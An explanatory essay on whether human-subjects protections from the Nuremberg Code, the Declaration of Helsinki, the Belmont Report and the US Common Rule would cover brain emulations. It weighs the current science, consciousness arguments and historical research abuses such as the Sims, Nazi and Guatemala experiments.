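# Human-subjects research protections applied to brain emulations: Nuremberg, Helsinki and Belmont

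## Brain emulations and the three codes of research ethics

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the causal workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has built one of a human brain. Those who want to build one want it largely as a research tool. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists rapid testing of neurological and psychiatric treatments among its uses. An emulation good enough for that purpose would also have the original person's memories, and might well object to some of the tests.

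Most principles in the existing rules for experiments on people come from three texts: the Nuremberg Code of 1947, the Declaration of Helsinki of 1964, and the Belmont Report, which a United States commission published in 1979. The Common Rule, a US federal regulation, gives many of the same principles legal force. These texts were written with biological human beings in mind, each with one body and one life. How far the protections would extend to an emulated person depends on what an emulation is, what the texts require, and who must meet those requirements.

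### How an emulation would work

To scan a brain, a laboratory fixes the tissue chemically, cuts it into sections tens of nanometres thick and images every section, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, the brain's wiring diagram. The procedure destroys the tissue, so laboratories currently do it after death.

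Researchers then have to turn the wiring into a model. They give each neuron an equation for how it converts incoming signals into outgoing ones. These equations require numbers such as the strength of each synapse (the junction between two neurons) and the time a cell takes to recover after firing. A connectome supplies few of these numbers, so researchers must get the rest from recordings of living brains or guess them. Finally, a computer runs the model, calculating each neuron's next state from its present one, while a simulated or robotic body provides sensations and carries out movements.

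A brain emulation differs from a chatbot that imitates a person. Zanichelli and colleagues use a distinction from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for the field: a simulation matches a system's outputs by any means that works, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causal process at a chosen level of biological detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary would convincingly reproduce the diarist's style and opinions. If you asked it about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would most likely invent something plausible, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the brain that produced it. A true emulation would recall the event or report that it had no memory of it.

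The distinction is only about mechanism. A crude emulation could converse less well than a good chatbot. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, which researchers would have to measure by comparing the emulation with a biological brain. Their report does not cover ethics, consciousness or the preservation of personality.

What makes an emulation so odd as a research subject follows from how it runs. Write s(t) for its complete state at time t: every voltage, synapse strength and chemical level in the model. Write x(t) for the input from its body, and F for the model's rules. Each step of the run is then

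s(t + Δt) = F(s(t), x(t))

All of the emulation's memories are stored in s, which is a list of numbers. Operators pause the emulation by no longer computing F. If they write s to storage, they have a restore point from which they can start the emulation again. Loading the same s on a second machine creates a copy, which matches the original exactly at the start and diverges from it once their inputs differ. Operators can also edit the emulation by changing some of the numbers in s. Changing them is trivial for a computer, but finding out which numbers hold a given memory is a hard scientific problem.

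An emulation's speed depends on how quickly the hardware computes the steps. If a machine computes 50 simulated seconds per second of calendar time, the emulation goes through 50 days of subjective time per calendar day. All of this would be expensive. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), estimates that a human-scale model needs 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, so one restore point could plausibly take up about as much.

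### Where the science stands

The table sets out the position in the five species that Zanichelli and colleagues survey.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring map | Models so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete, in about ten datasets | basic movement in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing in progress | single circuits and some reflexes |
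| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete for both sexes | whole-brain model of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | regions of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | about one cubic millimetre of cortex | feasibility runs with inferred wiring |

The fly best shows how much of a present-day brain model comes from measurement. In 2024 a Berkeley group, with Philip Shiu as first author, turned the fly connectome into a running model. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains where the model's components came from. The wiring and the number of contacts between cells came from the scan. A machine-learning program predicted each synapse's chemical transmitter from the images. The group used one value for each of the firing threshold, time constants and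 membrane resistance across the entire brain, since nobody can measure them cell by cell.

When the group activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the proboscis. A real fly extends its proboscis when it touches something sweet. The group tested the model's other predictions by using light to activate the cells involved in living flies, and confirmed some but not all of them. Schons adds in *Building Brains on a Computer* that most of the virtual brain stayed silent during the feeding test, and that the model did not fly, learn or sing.

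In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and showed a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and eating. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the published code was for a brain model based on Shiu's paper, and the new part, the link between brain and body, was still unreleased. The company plans a mouse brain within two years. Shiu is also an author of the State of Brain Emulation report and holds equity in Eon, as Zanichelli and colleagues disclose. Their minimum for an emulation includes nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome and a diversity of cell types. A model that uses the same electrical constants for every cell arguably lacks that diversity.

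Emulations of larger brains are much further off. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a model of a mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The team built it from databases that pool measurements from many animals, so it does not represent any individual mouse. For humans, the closest attempt in Schons's view is a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China, with 86 billion model neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. It ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so simulating about five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells, and cut the synapses to about 600 per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

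*Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes the newest project, a plan to train a model on data that scientists will collect over five years, and reports open questions about its feasibility and use. A model trained this way would not necessarily contain the wiring of any one brain, and without that wiring the "twin" would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

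A lack of data limits brain emulation more than hardware does, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025). No laboratory has recorded all the neurons of any animal's brain at single-cell resolution; the most anyone has recorded in the worm is about half. In mice, scattered light limits cellular imaging to roughly the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of the brain. For large brains, researchers would therefore have to infer what each cell does from its structure and molecules, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. Researchers also don't know which biological details an emulation needs. Hormones, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and the slow chemical signals that adjust whole circuits may all be necessary, but most models omit them.

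Mapping is a problem of quantity. The human sample amounts to 0.00007% of the brain, and people have fully proofread only 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 cells. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a LessWrong post, calculates that a whole human brain would need about 300 billion hours of proofreading at the sample's rate of 3.5 hours per neuron. That rate is already becoming outdated. Schons cites a 2023 estimate of 7 to 21 billion dollars for proofreading a mouse brain, but now thinks better tracing software and protein labels could bring the whole mouse map down to about 100 million dollars over five years.

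*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* suggests that emulations of brains with under a million neurons may arrive within the decade. For humans, it describes a coalition spending more than 10 billion dollars "in about a decade or more", which is a date for the effort, not for a finished emulation. Schons expects the first human brain on a computer in "the next few decades". The LessWrong post gives expert timelines of the mid-2040s at the earliest, generally for an emulation that runs for a few seconds, assuming that artificial general intelligence does not arrive first. Most of these estimates come from people who work in the field or want it to grow, so if they are wrong, they are probably too early.

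### The Nuremberg Code

In August 1947 American judges at Nuremberg gave judgment on 23 defendants, all but three of them physicians, for experiments on concentration-camp prisoners. Their judgment contained ten principles for permissible experiments. Shuster (1997), in *Fifty Years Later*, traces much of the wording to two physicians who helped the prosecution, Leo Alexander and Andrew Ivy. The judges made the consent requirement stricter than either had proposed, and added the subject's right to stop. In brief:

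1. Voluntary consent is essential. The subject must have legal capacity, be free of force, fraud and coercion, and understand the experiment's nature, duration, purpose, methods and hazards. Whoever initiates, directs or engages in the experiment is personally responsible for the quality of the consent.
2. The experiment should promise results that benefit society and that no other method can supply.
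3. It should build on animal experiments and on knowledge of the problem.
4. It should avoid all unnecessary physical and mental suffering and injury.
5. Nobody should conduct it with prior reason to expect death or disabling injury, except perhaps where the physicians are subjects too.
6. The risk should never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem.
7. Researchers should prepare against even remote possibilities of injury, disability or death.
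8. Only scientifically qualified people should conduct it.
9. The subject may end it on reaching a physical or mental state in which continuing seems impossible.
10. The scientist in charge must be ready to stop it if continuing is likely to cause injury, disability or death.

Points 1 and 9 of the Nuremberg Code let subjects protect themselves, while the other eight are duties of the researcher. Fifty years after the Code was written, Shuster wrote that no country had adopted all of it as law and no major medical association had adopted all of it as ethics. However, its consent requirement entered international law through Article 7 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), which binds the states that have joined the treaty.

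### The Declaration of Helsinki

The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, adopted its Declaration in 1964 "to protect all people from unethical human medical experimentation", according to the association's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*. The Declaration starts from the physician's duties, rather than from the subject's rights as the Nuremberg judges did. It requires researchers to weigh risks and burdens against the importance of the aim, obtain informed consent and let participants withdraw at any time. Since the 1975 revision, researchers have also had to submit the protocol to an independent ethics committee before they begin. Shuster reports the criticism that earlier versions let committee review supplement and even displace consent in research that doubled as treatment.

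The World Medical Association has revised its *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) repeatedly, most recently in October 2024, when it replaced "subjects" with "participants". The 2013 text addressed physicians and encouraged others to follow the principles, but the Association now holds that everyone involved in medical research should uphold them. This change matters for brain emulation because the field has as many engineers as doctors.

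Other changes concern who takes part in research and on what terms. The World Medical Association's *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community* lists recognizing participants' vulnerability, engaging with communities, and carefully distributing benefits, risks and burdens. Practical Neurology's *Updated World Medical Association Declaration of Helsinki for Medical Research Ethics Released* (2024) also lists guidance on treating consent as an ongoing process and on responsibly including groups under-represented in research.

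The World Medical Association cannot make law, so its Declaration of Helsinki has force only where a legislature, funder, journal or ethics board decides to apply it, and any of them can later stop applying it. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration replaced the Declaration with a standard called good clinical practice in its conditions for accepting certain foreign trials.

### The Belmont Report and the Common Rule

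In 1974, after the Tuskegee syphilis study became public, Congress set up the commission that wrote the Belmont Report. The report identifies three principles and ties each to a practice, and the Common Rule contains a matching requirement for each.

| Belmont principle | Meaning | Practice it governs | Counterpart in the Common Rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respect for persons | Treat people as able to decide for themselves, and protect those who are less able | Informed consent | Rules on what subjects must learn and how they agree (section 46.116) |
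| Beneficence | Do no harm; maximise benefits and minimise harms | Assessment of risks and benefits | Minimised risks, reasonable in relation to expected benefits (section 46.111) |
| Justice | Share the burdens and benefits of research fairly | Selection of subjects | Equitable selection (section 46.111) |

The Belmont Report is a statement of ethics and carries no penalties of its own. The US health department revised its research regulations in 1981 in light of the report, and in 1991 fifteen federal departments and agencies jointly issued the core of those regulations as the Common Rule. Under the rule, an ethics board (called an institutional review board in the United States) must approve a study before it starts and can suspend it later. Since the rule's last major revision, issued in 2017, agency heads' judgments about whether an activity falls under the rule must be consistent with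 Belmont's principles.

The Common Rule binds research that a participating agency conducts or supports, and agencies usually enforce it through their power to suspend or end funding. The Food and Drug Administration has similar regulations for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them. A company that ran emulations with private money and tested no regulated product could fall outside both. Some states close part of this gap. Maryland, for example, applies the federal standards to all human-subjects research within its borders. An American startup in a state without such a law might answer to no research regulator, even if its work violated the principles in every text in this history.

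### The example study

The example study is an imaginary experiment to which these rules can be applied. A laboratory scans ten donors and runs twenty copies of each, 200 in all, at 50 times normal speed for 30 calendar days. The researchers edit working memory, the capacity to hold a few items in mind while using them, in half of the copies and use the other half as controls. Each copy lives through 1,500 days, a little over four years, so together the copies live about 820 subject-years (a subject-year is one year of subjective time lived by one copy). The assumed speed is well beyond present estimates. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives a ceiling of about five times real time, at 20,000 to 80,000 dollars per hour for each emulation. Even at that slower speed, running 200 copies for a month would cost between 3 and 12 billion dollars.

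## Whether an emulation counts as a human subject

Before an ethics board could review the example study, it would have to know who the subjects are. The study involves ten donors and 200 copies, and the board owes duties only to those who fit the legal definition of a human subject. In the United States, the copies almost certainly don't. Whether they should depends mostly on whether an emulation can be conscious.

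### The Common Rule's definition

Section 46.102(e) of the US Common Rule, as reproduced in the health department (HHS) document *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), defines a human subject as "a living individual about whom an investigator" conducting research obtains information or biological samples through intervention or interaction with the individual, and then uses them. The definition also covers a living individual about whom the investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information or samples.

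The Common Rule's definition of "human subject" requires a "living individual", but the rule defines neither word. The phrase clearly excludes the dead. An emulation has no metabolism or cells, so in ordinary usage it isn't living. A lawyer could argue that "living" is there to separate people whom research can still harm from people whom it can't, which would put a conscious emulation among the living. That is a decent argument, but the lawyer would also have to show that the emulation is human, since a chimpanzee is a living individual too and nobody thinks the Common Rule covers chimpanzees.

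The "about whom" condition is easier to apply. The researchers in the example study obtain information about each copy by measuring it, and some of that information is also about the donor. A copy's memory of a childhood illness, for example, is information about the donor's childhood. What the copy says after three subjective years in the laboratory is mostly about experiences the donor never had. Its performance with an edited working memory falls somewhere in between, because it predicts how the donor would perform after the same change.

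Intervention includes "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment" for research purposes. Changing the numbers that make up an emulation's state would surely qualify, and so would rearranging its virtual room. Interaction includes communication, so talking to an emulation counts. Neither definition requires the subject to have a body.

Private information includes what someone has disclosed for a particular purpose and reasonably expects to stay private, such as a medical record. It is identifiable if the investigator can readily work out whose it is. Researchers usually prevent this by removing names from their data. That would be difficult with an emulation, because it could tell anyone who asked whose memories it has.

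An emulation therefore meets every part of the definition except "living individual". The consequences depend on whether the donor is alive.

Because current scanning methods destroy the brain, the donor is no longer a living individual. The emulation probably never was one, so the study may have no human subjects at all. But an emulation remembers the donor's family and friends. If a researcher asks it about the widow's depression and writes down the answer, the researcher has arguably obtained identifiable private information about a living individual, which would make the widow a human subject even if the emulation is not.

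A living donor would need a scan that leaves the brain intact, which nobody can yet perform. The scan would be an intervention, so the donor would be a subject from the start, and would remain one even without meeting the researchers again. The Congressional Research Service's *Updated Common Rule* explains that the rule covers studies that involve no intervention if they use identifiable private information. The rule's verb "generate" fits emulation particularly well, because every hour the emulation runs produces more information about what the donor remembers and how the donor would react.

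The board would therefore have to consider the risks to a donor with twenty copies, each able to reveal things the donor has never told anyone. It would not have to consider whether the copies minded being edited. If a copy begged the researchers to stop, the plea would matter legally only because it might disclose something private about the donor. Even this protection would end if the donor died during the run, although the death would not change the copies.

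| Part of the definition | Dead donor | Living donor | Emulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Living individual | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Information is about them | Yes | Yes, though less so as the copy diverges | Yes |
| Intervention or interaction | None while alive | The scan | Editing and conversation |
| Identifiable private information | Yes, but it no longer counts | Yes | Yes, if it can have private information at all |
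| Human subject? | No | Yes | Probably not |

US agencies could change the last column without a new statute. Under section 46.101(d), the head of an agency may apply some or all of the rule to a class of research outside it that the agency conducts, supports or regulates. Agencies must also re-examine the meaning of identifiable private information at least every four years, and keep a list of technologies that generate it. HHS could reasonably list brain scanning, but this would only help donors. According to Marshall University's comparison of the federal definitions, the Food and Drug Administration defines research as an experiment with a test article and "one or more human subjects", so giving a simulated drug to an emulation falls outside that definition unless the emulation already counts as a human subject.

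### What Helsinki covers

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) is wider in one respect, because its opening clause doesn't require the human to be alive. The clause covers medical research involving human participants, "including research using identifiable human material or data". A medical study that uses a dead donor's brain tissue, or the scan made from it, would come within its scope if the donor is identifiable.

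It is much less clear that the clause protects the emulation. *DoH2013 vs DoH2024* (Reiter, 2024) compares the old word "subjects" with the new word "participants", which fits an emulation that answers questions and performs memory tests. But the clause doesn't define "human", which is again the difficulty. During the revision, the World Medical Association held a meeting in Tel Aviv on big data, machine learning and AI. Even so, the clause is most naturally read as saying that data come from participants, so it would be strange if it also covered a participant who consists of data.

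### Work that isn't research

Both texts apply only to research, which the Common Rule defines as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. The example study, with its control group, clearly qualifies. But a company might make the same edits to the same copies to learn which settings make its emulated workers most productive. If it has no interest in general conclusions about memory, it can plausibly describe the work as product development, even though the copies go through the same four years.

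The Common Rule also lists activities that it deems not to be research, and several could cover uses of emulations. A historian who interviewed the emulation of a dead politician could call it oral history. Police who questioned a suspect's emulation under a court order would be gathering information for a criminal investigation. An intelligence agency could run a thousand copies of its best analyst as an authorized operational activity. Laws on assault, detention and employment protect biological people in much of what the rule omits, but they wouldn't protect an emulation that isn't legally a person.

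*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this gap in a technology much closer to use. A cognitive digital twin is a computer model of how one person thinks, which its operators keep updating with data on that person. In the paper's invented example, a clinic builds a twin of Diego, a patient with depression and anxiety, from therapy transcripts, prescriptions, sleep data and phone use. Before changing his treatment, the staff use the twin to test whether a blunt message about avoidance would motivate him or make him ashamed, and whether involving his family would help him take his medication or destroy his trust. The clinic is experimenting on a model of Diego, but it classifies the work as treatment planning. An employer could likewise simulate which staff will burn out or join a union, and call it workforce management.

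Bonagiri and colleagues propose basing duties on how a system is used, whatever its vendor calls it. Institutions that simulate people in high-stakes settings would need independent review in proportion to the risk. This is a sensible way to close the gap for Diego, but it doesn't protect the twin, because they treat a twin as a representation of a person and deliberately make no claim that it is conscious. A rule for emulations would also have to base duties on what the operators do to the model itself.

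### Whether an emulation would be conscious

The law excludes emulations because of what they are made of and how they began. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) argues that neither fact should affect moral status. On this view, two beings that function identically and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on silicon or was copied rather than born. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) similarly holds that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status.

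Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* gives a related test: if there were two versions of your brain and you couldn't tell from the inside which one you were, both would deserve equal moral weight. All of these principles assume that the emulation has experiences. If it has none, it can't be unsure which version it is.

The usual argument that an emulation would have experiences is functionalist. On this view, a state is pain because injury causes it and it causes wincing, avoidance and a wish for it to stop. Any state that plays this whole role is pain, whatever it is made of. An emulation reproduces the brain's causal relations by design, so it should have the pain too. Bostrom and Shulman accept this argument and state flatly that good enough human brain emulations would be conscious.

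They cite the philosopher David Chalmers for support. In his best-known argument for this view, surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the old neurons did. Your behaviour never changes, because your muscles keep receiving the same signals. If the finished artificial brain has no experience, then yours either vanished when one particular neuron was replaced or faded over months while you sincerely told everyone that colours looked as bright as ever. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that the experience would stay.

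This argument is quite persuasive about chips but less so about emulations, because each chip physically takes a neuron's place and passes real currents to its neighbours, while an ordinary computer works through a list of numbers. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap on preserving and potentially reviving people, describes a dispute over whether this difference matters. Some researchers think it is enough to compute the right input-output relations for the brain's relevant components. Others think the components must interact causally as they do in the brain, which might require neuromorphic hardware, meaning chips built to work like neurons. If the second group is right, the same restore point could be conscious on one machine and not on another, and an ethics board would have to ask what hardware the laboratory was using.

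*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) summarises the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's more radical case against emulation. A signal travels along a neuron as an electrical pulse, usually crosses to the next neuron as a chemical, and becomes electrical again. Mandelbaum argues that consciousness might arise from this conversion, and that the particular neural hardware might be essential to it. Chomanski infers that an emulation would have to copy the brain in much finer detail, perhaps below the level of the single neuron. A bigger computer could in principle do that, but if the hardware is essential, extra detail wouldn't help, because a program only represents the chemicals as numbers.

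Nobody has shown whether the electrical and chemical exchange between neurons produces consciousness, and building an emulation wouldn't settle the question. Sandberg, whom Chomanski quotes, describes brain emulation as a programme for testing its own philosophical and scientific assumptions. It could test whether a computer can reproduce a person's behaviour, but a successful emulation would say it was conscious whether or not it was, because it would reproduce the process that makes its donor say so.

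Bostrom and Shulman would see this as a point in their favour. They think a good theory of consciousness should explain why people talk about consciousness at all, and an emulation contains everything that produces that talk. They reject integrated information theory partly because it can assign almost no consciousness to a system, no matter how human its psychology is. Their requirement is reasonable, but a sceptic about emulation need not accept it.

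Expert opinion leans towards the functionalists. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters in February and March 2025 about digital minds, which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent put the probability that such minds are possible in principle at 90 percent, and the probability that someone will eventually create one at 73 percent. The median estimates by date were:

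| By the year | Probability that a digital mind exists |
| --- | --- |
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

Respondents judged brain simulations the type of system most likely to support experience in principle, but they expected machine-learning systems to do so first. Their dates are therefore little guide to when emulations will arrive. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who think digital minds are likely or important. They also report that a larger and more representative survey of AI researchers, which Caviola co-led, gave the same year, 2050, for a 50 percent chance of AI with subjective experience. This agreement offers some support for the dates but little evidence about consciousness, since no respondent had experimental evidence that philosophers lack.

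### Three rules for an uncertain subject

An ethics board has to decide how to treat emulations before the dispute over whether they are conscious is settled. It could exclude them until someone proves that they are conscious, weight their interests by the probability that they are, or treat them as full subjects from the start.

Sandberg defends a version of full treatment. His precautionary rule, as quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, is to assume that an emulation could have "the same mental properties as the original system" and to treat it accordingly. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals, so an emulated mouse would get a mouse's protections. A human emulation would be compared with a human. Sandberg offers the rule as advice about how to act, without claiming that emulations are conscious. In an interview with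 Gizmodo, he was more tentative, saying that following it would "perhaps" be best.

Suppose the board thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the copies in the example study are conscious. That is a sceptical figure by the standards of Caviola and Saad's respondents. The three rules then give these results:

| Rule | Subjects counted | Subject-years counted | If the copies are conscious (10%) | If they aren't (90%) |
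| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exclude until proven | 0 | 0 | 200 people go unprotected | Nothing is lost |
| Weight by probability | Equivalent of 20 | About 82 | The board has counted a tenth of the harm | Some research is lost or costs more |
| Treat as full subjects | 200 | About 820 | All 200 are protected | More research is lost or costs more |

The "20" in the table is an average, not an estimate that 20 of the copies are conscious and 180 aren't. All 200 run on the same kind of model and hardware, so whatever makes one of them conscious very likely makes the rest conscious too. The board therefore faces a 10 percent chance of having 200 subjects and a 90 percent chance of having none. Boards don't usually approve a study that risks disaster just because its average outcome is acceptable.

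Excluding emulations until someone proves they are conscious is a clear rule, and it is roughly what US law does now. But nobody can say what would count as proof. Behaviour can't serve as proof, for the reason given above, so the exclusion might never end. It would also be hardest on the earliest emulations. Gizmodo quotes a warning that the first conscious machines would suffer from all kinds of deficits and have no representatives on any ethics committee. A damaged emulation would describe its own experience badly, and a board looking for proof would take this as a reason to exclude it. Doctors have often been wrong about which humans deserved full protection, so excluding emulations by default needs more justification than researchers' convenience.

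Weighting by probability works tolerably for risks and benefits. If the editing would do a certain amount of harm to 200 people, the board counts a tenth of that harm and compares it with the expected benefit. The method works badly for consent, because a researcher can't obtain a tenth of a person's agreement. It could also let a protocol too harmful for human volunteers pass simply because the board was unsure whether anyone was being harmed, which would give a laboratory a reason to keep the board unsure.

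Full treatment is easier to apply, since boards already know what they owe to human adults. It can go wrong when an emulation differs from its donor. For example, a copy with impaired working memory may not be able to follow a long explanation as the donor could, and a board that assumed it could would protect it less well. The rule can also be very expensive. BioEdge quotes Sandberg as saying that if doctors may not withdraw life support from a human patient, then nobody may withdraw it from the emulation, and laboratories could end up supporting many incurable emulation "patients". Keeping all 200 copies running after the study would cost 4 to 16 million dollars an hour, based on the 20,000 to 80,000 dollars per hour cited earlier for one emulation.

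It seems better to choose protection by protection. Let p be the probability that the copies are conscious, H the harm that a protection would prevent if they are, and C what the protection costs, including any research it delays or prevents. On a simple comparison of expected costs, the protection is worth having when

p × H > C

At p = 0.1, the harm a protection would prevent has to be more than ten times the burden it imposes. Many protections easily pass this test. An hour's conversation with a copy before the editing begins takes 72 seconds of calendar time in a 30-day run at 50 times normal speed. Stopping the run for a copy that shows severe distress loses one data point. Running every copy for ever probably fails the test. A board that uses this approach starts from Sandberg's assumption and drops a protection only when its burden is out of proportion, so the laboratory has to make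 the case for dropping it. The approach can't put a value on consent, so a board that regards consent as a right would have to require it at any probability it took seriously.

### The objection that this is only software

Protecting a wide range of emulations as human subjects would have drawbacks. Caviola and Saad cite Joanna Bryson and colleagues for the concern that moral consideration for AI systems would come at the expense of humans. If an emulation feels nothing, review board time and research money spent on it are taken from patients who certainly can feel. Caviola and Saad also cite Carissa Véliz for the worry that such consideration lets the humans responsible for algorithmic harm avoid accountability. That worry is weaker here, because making something a research subject gives new duties to the investigators and none to the subject.

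The rule would also cover much less software than the objection suggests. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg recalls worrying about a small neural network, then realizing that it was simpler than the metabolism of the bacteria he squashed as he walked. He thought a sufficiently complex network might be worth caring about. On his principle, a model is due the same treatment as its original, so a model of one circuit in the visual cortex would get no protection, and a model of a fly would get the same protection as a fly. Human-subject rules would apply only to a model that reproduced a whole human brain closely enough to behave like the person it was copied from. No existing model comes near that, so nearly all computational neuroscience could continue unchanged. The cut-off would be awkward for models that almost met it, much as it is for brain organoids, the small pieces of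 brain-like tissue that laboratories grow from human stem cells.

Researchers could still study an emulation that counted as a human subject. Much research on human subjects carries minimal risk or less. Memory tests, interviews and observation could all continue on emulations with a review board's approval.

The rest of the objection is still serious. A main attraction of emulations is the chance to test treatments quickly, including ones too dangerous to test on people. Full protection would rule out many of the studies that only an emulation makes possible. If the copies feel nothing, patients would go without treatments for no reason, and at p = 0.1 the copies are nine times as likely to feel nothing as to feel something. Bostrom and Shulman partly answer this. They accept that limited harm to a digital mind might sometimes be justified where similar harm to a human would be, but think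 the exceptions may be narrower, because developers may be able to build digital minds that achieve the same goals without suffering. A laboratory that wanted to test a drug on one memory circuit could often emulate the circuit without the rest of the person. Studies that need the whole brain and would seriously harm it may have no such substitute, and a board that applied Sandberg's rule would have to refuse some research that would have harmed nobody.

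## Past research abuses and the denial of full personhood

Refusing research that would have harmed nobody is a real loss, and the main reason to accept it is historical. Researchers have repeatedly experimented on people whom law or custom already treated as less than full persons, and they usually had a justification. A laboratory could reuse most of those justifications for emulations with little rewording. It is less clear that they would be as bad when applied to emulations, because the earlier victims were human beings and everyone around them could see it.

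### Owned and captive subjects

In the 1840s J. Marion Sims, a surgeon in Montgomery, Alabama, was looking for a way to repair vesicovaginal fistula, a hole between the bladder and the vagina that a long labour can cause. Slaveholders also wanted a cure, because the injury reduced their profits. In the summer of 1845 Sims wrote to nearby plantation owners asking for cases. The women he received included Lucy, 17, Betsey, 18, and Anarcha, 19, who had recently had a stillbirth. *Honoring the enslaved African American foremothers of modern women's health* reports that Sims asked the owners for permission and offered to keep the women for experiments if the owners met some of the costs. He operated until 1849 in a small hospital behind his house. The law did not require Anarcha's consent to any of her operations, of which *The Legacy of James Marion Sims* reports 30.

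A laboratory could likewise claim to own an emulation, and under current law it would probably be right. The emulation would be a file, and its owner could lend it to a researcher much as slaveholders lent Betsey. No law punishes anyone for killing an emulation, whereas Alabama's 1819 constitution, at least on paper, punished anyone who maliciously killed or maimed a slave as if the victim had been free and white.

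The parallel is weaker here because the exclusions came about differently. Alabama's lawmakers lived among enslaved people and chose to make them property. Nobody has made a comparable choice about emulations, since the phrase "living individual" in the Common Rule was written before there was any serious prospect of building one. Once somebody builds an emulation, regulators will no longer have that excuse for excluding it.

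Researchers have also experimented on people they did not own but whom others had imprisoned. Weindling, von Villiez and colleagues (2016), in *The victims of unethical human experiments and coerced research under National Socialism*, linked camp records, court files and compensation claims to count the people German researchers used as coerced subjects. They confirmed 15,754 victims and found another 12,005 possible ones. At least 4,120 of the confirmed victims died. In 2,956 of those cases, researchers used the bodies of people such as murdered psychiatric patients or executed prisoners. The other 1,164 died during an experiment or afterwards, and some of them were killed because the perpetrators wanted no witnesses.

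Racial doctrine explains part of this selection, especially at Auschwitz from late 1942, but not all of it. About 20 percent of the confirmed victims were Jewish and 2 percent Roma or Sinti, although the ethnicity of many of the rest is unknown. The researchers also used captured British commandos and a Swiss conscientious objector. They infected a priest, Leon Michałowski, with malaria in August 1942 and were able to use him again in freezing experiments that October because he was still a prisoner.

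The American experiments in Guatemala followed a similar pattern but killed fewer people. Between 1946 and 1948, a US Public Health Service team under John Cutler studied whether penicillin could prevent syphilis and gonorrhoea. The team first let infected sex workers pass the diseases to prisoners and soldiers, as *Global Health Perspectives on Race in Research* recounts. This produced few cases, so the team started introducing infectious material directly with swabs. A later US commission found that the researchers had deliberately exposed 1,308 people, according to *Presidential Commission found gross violations in Guatemalan studies* (2015). They included psychiatric patients, and the people who ran the institutions gave permission.

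An emulation would be both property and a captive, since it could not leave the machine that ran it. This is the strongest parallel between these cases and emulations, because it depends on who controls the subject rather than on what the subject is.

### Supposed biological difference

Many American doctors in the early twentieth century believed that syphilis took a different course in Black people, damaging the heart and blood vessels more and the nervous system less. This belief helped give the Tuskegee study its scientific purpose. The Public Health Service ran the study in Macon County, Alabama, from 1932 to 1972 to observe untreated syphilis in Black men. In Sims's day, people commonly claimed that Black women tolerated pain better than white women. Neither belief rested on good evidence, and both made it easier for doctors to do things to Black patients that they would have hesitated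 to do to white ones.

For emulations, the corresponding claim is "it is only a copy", which can mean two things. It might mean that the emulation is replaceable because others from the same scan are running. Josef Mengele's experiments on twins at Auschwitz provide a fairly direct answer. He collected twins because two nearly identical bodies make a good comparison, and Weindling and colleagues have identified 618 of the people he used. Nobody thinks that a twin's suffering mattered less because the other twin existed.

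Someone else might mean that the emulation only imitates a mind and feels nothing. This claim is a poor match for the historical ones. The beliefs about Black patients were false claims about their bodies, and doctors could have discovered they were false by examining people properly. An emulation really is made of something different from a brain, and examining it would confirm that difference without showing whether it matters.

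One argument against treating research subjects as a lower kind of being is that researchers choose them because they resemble the people the research is meant to help. This argument works well against the historical cases. Sims went on to use his operation on white women. In 1944 a Viennese doctor, Wilhelm Beiglböck, used Roma and Sinti prisoners at Dachau to test methods of making seawater drinkable. *Erwin Deutsch, the Eppinger Clinic* puts their number at 40 to 60 and reports that some became so thirsty that they sucked water out of cleaning rags. The results were meant for German servicemen and would have been worthless if the bodies of Roma prisoners had worked differently.

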